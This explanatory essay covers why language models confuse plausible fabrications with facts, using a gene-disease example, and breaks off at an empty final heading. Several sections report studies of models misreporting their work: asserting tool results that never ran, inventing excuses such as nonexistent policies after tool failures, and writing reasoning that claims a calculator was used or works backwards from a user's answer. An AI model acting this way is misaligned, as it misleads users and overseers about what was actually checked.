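# Why language models cannot reliably tell facts from plausible fabrications, and what missing evidence can show

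## What it means to check a claim with a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing (web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts), after which it can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Many people also ask it whether something is true. For example, a researcher compiling a list of disease genes may ask a model whether a particular gene is associated with a disease and get a fluent yes or no within seconds. The reliability of that answer depends on what the model learned in training and whether it looked anything up before replying.

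Suppose a field has 1,000 candidate claims of the form "gene G is associated with disease D", meaning that people who carry certain variants of the gene get the disease more or less often than other people do. Suppose also that 5% of these claims are true, so 50 are true and 950 are false. These numbers are illustrative. The actual share may be far from 5%, and often nobody knows it. In this example, someone who answered "no" to all 1,000 claims without reading anything would be right 950 times, so a high score on such questions is poor evidence that any checking took place.

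### What training leaves in the model

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The capitalised name DEEPSEEK, for instance, can come out as D, EEP, SEE and K. For any sequence so far, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This is next-token prediction, and it gives every text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

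p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". When someone asks about gene G, the model computes the probability of the word "yes" the same way it would for a comma in a recipe.

These probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives high probability to the texts in the collection. This stage produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the company's research, points out that no labels mark the statements in those texts as true or false. Training supplies only examples of fluent language. It treats a sentence about gene G from a careful review the same way as a sentence from a study that later failed to replicate.

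In the next stage, post-training, developers give the base model examples of good replies and reward it for better ones. This turns it into an assistant that answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Post-training reduces false statements considerably, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that error rates of this kind have fallen substantially since the early models. It also affects how often the assistant replies "I don't know", but it does not add a store of documents for the assistant to consult.

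Pretraining does not leave such a store in the model either, because the model has too little capacity to hold its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. The models held about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper also cites a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the same figure applies to that model (the largest in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights), its total capacity is around 29 billion bits. That is one bit, enough to record a single yes or no, for every 500 or so tokens of training text. On real text, the models in the experiments memorised particulars until their capacity was full, then increasingly learned reusable patterns instead.

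The same experiments bear on whether a user can find out if a model was trained on a particular paper about gene G. Morris and colleagues extrapolate from their results that most modern models have too much training data for anyone to tell reliably, from the model alone, whether an average text was part of it. The model's output doesn't settle the question either, because a model can produce a true sentence about a gene from what the literature generally says, just as it can correctly add two numbers without having seen that sum in training.

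Researchers who want a model to name its sources have to build in that ability. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes one method, which gives every document in the pretraining collection a unique identifier and then trains the model on examples whose replies include the identifier of the source document. Another approach searches the training text without changing the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for long stretches of a model's output that also occur word for word in the training text. The tool searches an index outside the model's weights, and building that index requires access to the training text. Exact matching can also fail when the wording changes. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code, renaming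 the variables broke the matches into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing a sentence about gene G would presumably cause similar trouble.

A model on its own has nothing to search. To look something up, it needs a tool, which is a function (such as a web search or a database query) that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. The software then adds the result to the prompt, the text the model receives. If the model has no tool and the prompt contains no document, the model processes the question about gene G with the same computation it uses for any other text.

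### Hallucination, in two senses

In OpenAI's account, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their colleagues. It confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong.

Next-token prediction helps explain this. After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", the patterns of English make it nearly certain that a date will follow, but they don't determine which date. Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that a base model should spell correctly but may still fabricate the date if the birthday is absent from the training text. Models also have trouble with facts that appear there only once. The researchers expect these errors from pretraining alone, before the later stages of training, but the chatbot that gave three birthdays was a finished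 product. So were ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which the same researchers asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. Their answers were a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, all of them wrong.

In both cases, the disagreement reveals the fabrication. A user who asked for the birthday only once would have seen one date, formatted like a correct one. Even repeating the question may not help much with gene G, because there are only two possible answers and three guesses can easily agree.

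OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which is now the common meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word back to machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the source sentence. Research on automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. Later, the standard of comparison shifted from the document to the world. The paper gives an example in which these two standards conflict. A model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general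 question answering would call it correct.

Some researchers still use "hallucination" in the older sense, to mean a statement that lacks support, but they may look for that support in the training data instead of a document in the prompt. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that has no separate notion of truth. In this framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training text can contain, so a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which studies training methods that limit what a model can reveal about any single text, states that a correct fact therefore counts as a hallucination if the training data do not support it.

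The gene claim can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model states that G is associated with D. If the association is real but appears nowhere in the training text, the statement is true but still a hallucination in the sense of lacking support. If the association is spurious but a much-cited early study reported it, the statement is false despite having plenty of support. A researcher deciding whether the pair belongs on a list cares more about the second case, so it makes sense to keep "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods and to call a true statement without a source unsupported. The theoretical results need more care, because a bound on one kind of error is not necessarily a bound on the other.

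Whatever the standard of comparison, some claims cannot be evaluated against it. Liu and colleagues propose a definition of hallucination that allows for this by labeling each claim true, false or unknown relative to a stated standard. A claim that nobody can evaluate against the standard is unknown and does not count as a hallucination. For someone checking a claim, though, "unknown" covers two quite different situations.

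### The four results of a check

A check of the claim about gene G can end in four ways.

| Result | What happened | In the case of gene G |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A source states the claim, or the claim follows from it | A genetic study reports the association |
| Contradicted | A source states something incompatible with the claim | A large study tested the pair and reports that there is no association |
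| Searched for and not found | A search ran, in a known place, and nothing it returned settles the claim | A query for G and D in a gene database comes back empty |
| Not checked | No search ran, or the search broke down | The model answered from its weights, or the database timed out |

Many fact-checking agencies mark a claim as refuted when no supporting evidence exists, without offering any evidence against it, according to the instructions for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The dataset's annotators had to relabel such claims as "not enough evidence". Language models used as judges seem to make the same mistake. *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a model's encyclopedic knowledge and then verifies it, gives its judge a strict rule, with three worked examples, that a claim is never refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. According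 to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses missing evidence with refutation and inflates the count of false claims.

Some claims are hard to label even with good instructions. *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that take several facts to verify, discusses the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie by an American director. Evidence that an English director made a film in 2010 conflicts with the word "American" but doesn't settle the claim, since Bale could have starred in another film that year. When an additional annotator labelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority's. Merging "refuted" and "not enough information" into one class raised agreement to 90%, and the dataset uses the merged class. The merged labels are more consistent, but they don't separate refuted claims from those that lack evidence, a distinction that a checker needs.

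"Searched for and not found" is confused with "not checked" for a different reason, which is that the two can look identical in writing. "I found no evidence that gene G is associated with disease D" is a natural sentence for a model to write after searching three databases, and it is just as natural after a search that crashed or when the model has no search tool. The sentence reports an observation only in the first case. That observation may justify lowering the probability of the claim below 5%, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find a real association. If the search never ran, there is no reason to change the probability. Neither *AVeriTeC* nor *LLMpedia* has a label for a check that did not take place.

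*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one way a model can report a tool's result without the tool having run. The study ran 13 models in a harness, the software that passes a model's requests to its tools, and examined the runs that failed. Among the commercial models, 469 failed runs contained no tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The harness gave priority to the final answer and stopped before running the tool, so the answer stated a result that no tool had returned. A reader of the transcript would see a request followed by a confident finding. The models were fairly old by 2026 standards (they included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the rates depend as much on the harness as on the models. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% under a different interface.

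Models also fabricate when a tool runs but fails. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) separates the tool's failure from the model's, which occurs when the model reports an outcome it never observed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured the model's failures on 1,024 test items, each with a tool call that returned an unusable result. Under a system prompt (the standing instructions to an assistant) like those in real products, 14.10% of replies either asserted a value that the returned data could not support or declined with an invented excuse, such as a nonexistent policy. The share reached 24.67% under the prompt of CrewAI, a commercial framework. Every search in the test was designed to fail, so these are rates per failed search, and the rate per question in ordinary use should be much lower. The items also imitate companies' internal systems, so the figures may not transfer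 to searches of the medical literature.

The most important factor was whether the tool signalled its failure. One added sentence, which required the model to write a status line ("OK" or "FAILED") before its answer, cut the share of dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%.

A label can also be wrong after a search has succeeded. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined verdicts of "not enough information" that a verification system returned even though it had complete evidence. In some cases the model acting as judge abstained. In others a later validation step overwrote its verdict. Twice, for example, two passages together supported a claim and the judge marked each as partial support, but the claim failed because the system required a single passage to support all of it. Someone who saw only the final label for gene G could not tell such a case from an empty search, and a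 status line would not help, because the retrieval had worked. Distinguishing the two requires a record of the query, the place searched and the passages returned.

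## How a model turns a question into a probability

When a researcher types "Is gene G associated with disease D? Answer yes or no", the model replaces each token of the question with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model, usually a transformer, then updates these vectors in a series of layers. By the last layer, the final token's vector carries information from all the tokens before it. The model uses this vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

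These scores can be of any size, including negative. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

p(token) = e^(score of that token) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Suppose for now that the only tokens are "yes", with a score of 2.0, and "no", with a score of 1.2. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.2 is about 3.32, the probability of "yes" is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 3.32), or 69%. Only the gap of 0.8 between the scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would give the same probability.

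In practice, some probability goes to other openings, such as "It" (as in "It depends"). If these take half of the total, the probability of "yes" is 34.5%, and 69% is its share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Developers can also divide all the scores by a number, called the temperature, before applying the formula. A temperature of 0.5 turns 69% into 83%, and a temperature of 2 turns it into 60%, although the weights and the question are the same.

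The 69% therefore measures how strongly the weights favour "yes" over "no" as the next token in this text. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, about 69 of every 100 runs will answer "yes". The formula doesn't count studies or weigh their quality. A model could give 69% to each of the 1,000 candidate claims in the earlier example, of which only 50 are true, without any error in the arithmetic. The model is calibrated at this level if claims that get 69% are true 69% of the time, which someone can only establish by comparing many such answers with the facts.

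The formula also cannot return "not found", because it always distributes the full 100% over the vocabulary, however little the model learned about G and D. An equal split between "yes" and "no" is still ambiguous, because it could come from conflicting studies in the training text or from no studies at all.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

People use "the model's probability" for at least four different quantities.

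| Quantity | How to obtain it for gene G |
|---|---|
| Next-token probability | Give the model "Gene G is associated with" and read the probability that the name of disease D comes next |
| Sentence probability | Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in "Gene G is associated with disease D" |
| Probability of "true" | Put the whole claim in the prompt, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true" or "yes" |
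| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is and read the figure it writes, such as "90%" |

The next-token probability can be low for a true claim because the model divides probability among other true continuations too. If gene G is associated with 20 diseases and the model treats them equally, each gets at most 5%. The probability can also be high for a false claim. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained models on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and compared the probability of "Copperton" after "is" and after "is not". When the training text stated the facts directly, the two probabilities were nearly equal. The models had learned that the words go together, but not what the sentence claims.

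A sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and word choice. Suppose one version of the claim about gene G has 10 tokens, a wordier version has 20, and each token has a probability of 0.8 given the text before it. The short version then has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the long one 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. The short version is about nine times as probable, though both make the same claim. Replacing a common verb that has a probability of 0.4 with an unusual one at 0.04 lowers the sentence's probability by a factor of ten, if the probabilities of the later words stay the same. A false sentence can therefore easily be more probable than a true one because it is shorter and more conventionally worded.

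Averaging the probability per token removes most of the effect of length. In the example, both versions average 0.8. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of wording, and it separates true from false answers poorly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, 784 factual questions. The average was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, with so much overlap that Kazei considers the average unusable as a predictor. The five false answers with the highest averages were all around 0.95.

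Asking the model whether the claim is true also avoids the problem of length, because the claim is part of the prompt and the model scores only the verdict. The scores still depend on the wording of the question and on any general tendency towards one answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, whether it was sure it knew various athletes, films, cities and songs. "Yes" scored higher than "no" even for names where the model had answered every test question wrongly.

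A bias like this could account for the whole 69% in the example. If a model adds 0.8 to the score of "yes" by default, it gives 69% to a claim it has no information about. Asking the opposite question, whether it is false that G is associated with D, can reveal the bias. If the model again gives "yes" 69%, it has assigned a total of 138% to two claims that can't both be true.

When a model states its confidence, it generates the figure as text, and the software doesn't copy the 69% into it. If the model writes "90", that number may have had a probability of only 0.3, with "80" and "95" only slightly less likely. Post-training can bring stated figures closer to actual accuracy, but this has to be tested for each model. The difference between the probability of a reply's wording and confidence in an answer is clearest when a model says that it doesn't know. In Kazei's experiment, such replies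 had high probabilities per token because they were fluent, conventional sentences, even though they expressed no confidence in any answer.

### How the network recalls a fact

The score of "yes" can reflect something about gene G only if what the network learned about G reaches the end of the question. Two parts of each layer can contribute to this. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined how the two divide the work in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion weights. For each model, they chose about 1,200 statements with the ending removed that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

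They first blocked attention from the last position to the subject's name, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

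Geva and colleagues then looked at what information about the subject builds up in the network in the meantime. They took the vector at the last token of the subject's name and translated it into the vocabulary words that scored highest. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words, not counting common words, also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they switched off ten consecutive MLPs in the early layers of GPT-2, that share dropped by about 88%. Switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%, so the early MLPs seem to supply most of the detail.

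Finally, the network has to select one detail from this collection. For 68.2% of the statements, the model's final answer was the top word in the information that attention delivered to the last position in at least one layer. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was picking out the detail that fits the relation rather than passing along whatever was most prominent.

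This account has some gaps. Translating intermediate vectors into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, and blocking attention in some layers doesn't remove information that has already moved in other layers. The details also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention.

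Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their results don't show what happens when the network never learned the fact. For someone checking a claim, this is the biggest gap. Presumably the early layers still gather whatever usually goes with a name like G, attention still selects something from it, and softmax still produces a probability. To answer "I don't know" instead, the model needs some other signal that the information is missing.

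### Features for familiar names

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a candidate for this signal. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a vector inside the model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the vector space, and researchers can often work out what it represents from the texts that activate it.

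The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they searched for features that were active on one group of names and inactive on the other. The features that best separated the groups did so for all four types of name and appeared in the middle layers. For example, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

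To test whether these features affect the model's behavior, the researchers added the features' directions to the model's vectors while it ran, a technique known as steering. Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it abstain on almost all of them, and also on a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature made it abstain slightly less often. In one case, it made up an answer to a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, that it had declined to answer without steering.

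When the researchers altered the weights to stop the network from writing in the unknown-name direction, the model abstained much less often. The effect on abstention therefore doesn't depend only on adding an artificial vector to the model. The researchers also steered with random features for comparison. However, the steering vectors were about twice as long as the vectors they were added to, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

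The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but steering with their features changed abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training used a distinction that pretraining had already produced. They also found a link to recall. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, particularly in the parts of the network that read out attributes.

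Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models. The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model behaved like a base model and completed the sentence with "Pickleball". With that formatting, it answered as an assistant and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

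Researchers traced which features influenced the reply and found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, and the model replied "Basketball". This model therefore appears to decline to answer by default unless it recognises the name.

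Interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it abstain on the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

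### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

This arrangement can fail because a model can recognise a name without having the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

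The researchers found that several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and that none of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Suppressing these features in the Karpathy question strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model abstain. Activating them in the Batson question made it invent an answer. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off abstention even though the model couldn't recall a paper he had written. It gave a plausible guess instead, a well-known paper from his field.

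If the same thing happens with genes, the riskiest questions pair a famous gene with a disease in which nobody has studied it. The name would switch off the default "I don't know", and the gene's general reputation would make "yes" plausible. An obscure gene might be safer to ask about, because the model would be more likely to abstain. This is an extrapolation, since neither study tested genes or questions about whether two things are related.

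The model can also recall a wrong fact while the rest of the process works as usual. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the steering experiments with a different tool and in other languages as well as English. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering affected this answer too. The mechanism controls whether the model gives an answer, and it works the same way when the answer is false.

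A familiar name may influence a model's answer even when the evidence is in the prompt. Another post, *entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, describes giving Llama 3.1 medical cases that mentioned Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary. Her name shifted the model's yes-or-no answers by an amount that depended on how well the case matched her history. In free-text answers, it moved isolation and quarantine to the top of the model's list of public health measures regardless of the laboratory results. This is exploratory work on a single name, but a famous gene's name might also influence a model's answer about a negative study pasted into the prompt.

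### Models differ in their default

Kazei's 2026 experiments show that at least one model does not abstain by default. The experiments used 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training text (such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards), and events after the training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B abstained 147 times, always on questions about later events. It answered all 296 questions about earlier facts and got 156 wrong. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that some sign of a recent date, usually a year in the question, seems to trigger abstention.

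Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude 3.5 Haiku. It abstained on 97.5% of the later-event questions that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training explains the difference. For Llama 3, Meta looked for questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The published report on Qwen3 describes no such step. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise people and projects, finds a similar division among its models. Some often reply that they don't know a name, while others always write a confident-looking biography.

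Training data can also weaken a model's learned tendency to abstain. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), models abstained less and fabricated more on questions about unknown individuals as spurious correlations became stronger. Such a correlation gives the model a basis for an answer even when it has no fact about the individual.

Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B, with vectors ranging from about a third to almost twice the normal length. On 30 questions that the model had answered falsely, a strong push towards abstention made every reply begin with words typical of a refusal, usually "As" (from "As of my knowledge cutoff"). Only 30% of the complete replies declined to answer, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal vectors, produced about the same share of refusals.

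Pushing in the opposite direction turned most of the model's abstentions into false answers but left nearly all its correct answers intact. So the direction controls how the reply begins, but what can follow still depends on whether the model has the fact, and removing an "I don't know" does not uncover hidden knowledge.

Kazei also searched 32,768 features for one that marks false answers and found none, though several were associated with abstention. A false answer looked like an ordinary attempt to answer without the fact. The dictionary of features only partially reconstructed the model's vectors, so such a signal could exist outside it. The study also has a single author and used small models, with Qwen3-1.7B grading its own answers. A second grading by a larger model with web search agreed substantially but not completely with the first.

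### Having the fact and still not using it

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that models can give false answers even when they know the right fact. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names without searching. They also used separate questions to test whether the model knew the relevant facts about each scientist.

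Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The models made many of these errors even though they answered the separate questions correctly. A model may therefore correctly state what a study found about gene G but still ignore that finding when it gives a verdict on G and D.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that are frequent in the training text. One of their examples describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers the names Einstein and Fermi. The link between relativity and Einstein is so common that it may outweigh the word "not". In their model, the odds of the wrong answer depend on two ratios:

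p(wrong answer) ÷ p(right answer) ≳ (frequency of the misleading association ÷ frequency of the correct one) × (strength with which each leads to its answer)

If the misleading association is common enough, the right side is greater than 1 and the wrong answer is more probable. However, Hu and colleagues assume in the derivation that the decisive fact in the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which is close to assuming the failure they set out to explain. Even the worst configuration chose the right scientist in more than 60% of cases, so the text of the prompt must often outweigh the misleading association. The formula describes the cases where it doesn't, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the error if the two candidates appeared together in their training data.

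### What written reasoning changes

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This changes the calculation because the reasoning becomes part of the text that the model continues. The model can recall a fact about gene G, write it down, do the same for disease D, and then compare the two. Each additional token also involves another pass through the network, so the model does more computation before it answers.

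It also changes what the final probability means. Suppose the model would argue for "yes" in 7 of 10 attempts and for "no" in the other 3. After an argument for "yes", the probability of "yes" may be 99%, and after an argument for "no", it may be 1%. The overall probability is the average over all the arguments that the model might write:

p(yes) = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 70%

In a single attempt, the probability of the last word is 99% or 1%. That number mostly measures whether the verdict agrees with the argument just above it. Finding the 70% requires running the question several times.

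Reasoning does not give the model a new source, though. If a model without a search tool invents a study in the second line of its reasoning, its verdict may follow logically from that study.

The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers compared three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same Transformer Circuits Thread publication. In one, which required the square root of 0.64, the features inside the model matched the written steps, and the model did compute the square root of 64. In another, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though they note that their method could have missed one.

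In the third case, the user supplied an answer to the cosine problem, supposedly worked out by hand. The model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written reasoning changed to reach the new one. The same kind of hint didn't change the result in the square-root problem. The researchers picked these examples because they already suspected what they would find, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

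It is safer to ask about gene G without mentioning the expected answer. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure G is associated with D, can you confirm?", the model may give reasons that start from the user's guess.

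## How far to trust a yes or no on whether two things are related

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a model separates related pairs from unrelated ones. Sensitivity is the share of true claims it accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims it rejects. Suppose a researcher asks a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.4 to judge 1,000 candidate claims about genes and diseases, of which 50 are true. The model accepts 45 of the 50 true claims and 570 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of its 615 yes answers, about 7%, are correct.

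The researcher already knew that 5% of the claims were true, so a yes adds very little. A no is somewhat more informative. The model answers no to 385 claims and is wrong about 5 of them, so a claim that gets a no has a 1.3% chance of being true.

A yes is unreliable here mainly because false claims outnumber true ones 19 to 1. If the same model judged 500 true and 500 false claims, 60% of its yeses would be right. Higher sensitivity would hardly help with the original list, because even if the model accepted all 50 true claims, only 8% of its yeses would be right. Higher specificity would help a lot, making 32% of the yeses right at a specificity of 0.9 and 83% at 0.99. The value of a yes therefore depends mainly on how reliably the model rejects false claims, including those that sound true.

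### Names that appear together

Two names can appear together in hundreds of papers even if the things they name are unrelated. Laboratories that study disease D may measure gene G as a routine control, or reviews may list G among the genes found not to matter. Pretraining on each of these papers makes the model more likely to predict one name after seeing the other. Its score for "yes" can reflect that link between the names, whatever the papers concluded.

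*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in 32 models that predate chat assistants. The models, mostly versions of BERT, fill in a missing word, as in "Barack Obama was born in ___". The researchers counted how often the relevant words appeared together in the training text, Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then tested three shortcuts that a model could use instead of knowing the fact.

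| Heuristic | What the model predicts | Effect in BERT-base | Effect in BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The word that completed this very sentence in the training text | 2.95 | 4.14 |
| Pattern with object | The word that most often goes with the phrase, such as "was born in", whoever the subject is | 12.42 | 9.27 |
| Subject with object | The word that most often appears with the subject, whatever the phrase between them | 18.54 | 19.81 |

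The effects are differences in percentage points between matched cases. To measure the effect of how often a subject and object appear together, for example, the researchers took the two words that appear most often with the subject and compared how often the model predicted each in the same sentence. In some sentences the more frequent of the two was wrong, as in "Paris is not the capital of", which one model completed with "France".

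Such comparisons assume that no unmeasured property of the text affects both the counts and the predictions, and nobody can test that assumption. Elazar and colleagues also point out that relying on associations is sensible when a fact is missing from the training text, as when a model that has never read where Enrico Fermi was born guesses an Italian city. But the facts they tested came from Wikipedia, which the models had read.

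Two years later, Zhang and colleagues found that models store co-occurrence and factual association in different places. They wrote two kinds of training text for invented facts, such as Copperton being the capital of Andoria. One stated each fact directly. The other implied it by giving each of several cities a colour and then mentioning the colour of Andoria's capital, so Copperton appeared with Andoria no more often than the other cities did.

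After either kind of training, Llama 3 8B answered all direct questions about the facts correctly. On questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it got 38.8% right after training on the direct text and 92.5% after training on the indirect text. The researchers then reset the newly trained weights, layer by layer, to their earlier values. They found that what the model had learned as co-occurrence depended on the middle layers, while the knowledge it could reason with depended on the lowest third. These were small sets of invented facts added after pretraining, so the division may be less clean for facts that appear in thousands of training documents.

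Newer models still follow associations when they shouldn't. Hu and colleagues, who tested models on pairs of similar scientists, also wrote 500 everyday questions in which a common association points to the wrong answer. In one example of the problem, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, the Gemini model made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. The questions were designed to trigger this mistake, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they show how much models differ.

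Repeating the question is a poor way to detect this kind of error. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, models' answers were more consistent across ten runs, even when wrong, if the names in the question and answer appeared together more often. The models also reported more confidence in those answers.

### Statements the model has met before

If a researcher pastes a study into the prompt and asks whether it supports the claim about G and D, the model's answer should depend only on the study. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* that the answer also depends on whether the claim is familiar.

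The researchers gave models a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the premise establishes the conclusion. To create cases where the right answer is no, they replaced the relation in the premise with a random one. For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not establish that he is a politician from Texas. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, and took "true" as a sign that the conclusion was attested, meaning that the training text contains it in some form.

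LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to say wrongly that a random premise established a conclusion when it considered the conclusion attested. The figure was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. The researchers call this attestation bias. LLaMA and PaLM had only been through pretraining, so the bias seems to begin there, and GPT-3.5's post-training did not remove it. A check by hand found that the random premise did establish the conclusion in 9.6% of the test items, so some of the apparent errors were correct answers.

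The same models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion when its wording was more common than that of the premise. This could matter for gene G, because "is associated with" is one of the most common phrases in genetics. A model may treat a passage that reports something narrower in less common words, such as a change in the gene's activity in one tissue, as support for an association.

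Removing the names can weaken the bias. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work that replaced names with labels for their type. It proposes a different remedy, in which the model generates other examples of the same inference and the answers to those examples serve as extra evidence. Someone checking a pasted study could replace the names with "gene X" and "disease Y" in both the study and the question, so that the model has less to recall. This only works with a document in the prompt, because otherwise a question about an unnamed gene has no answer.

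### What the literature leaves out

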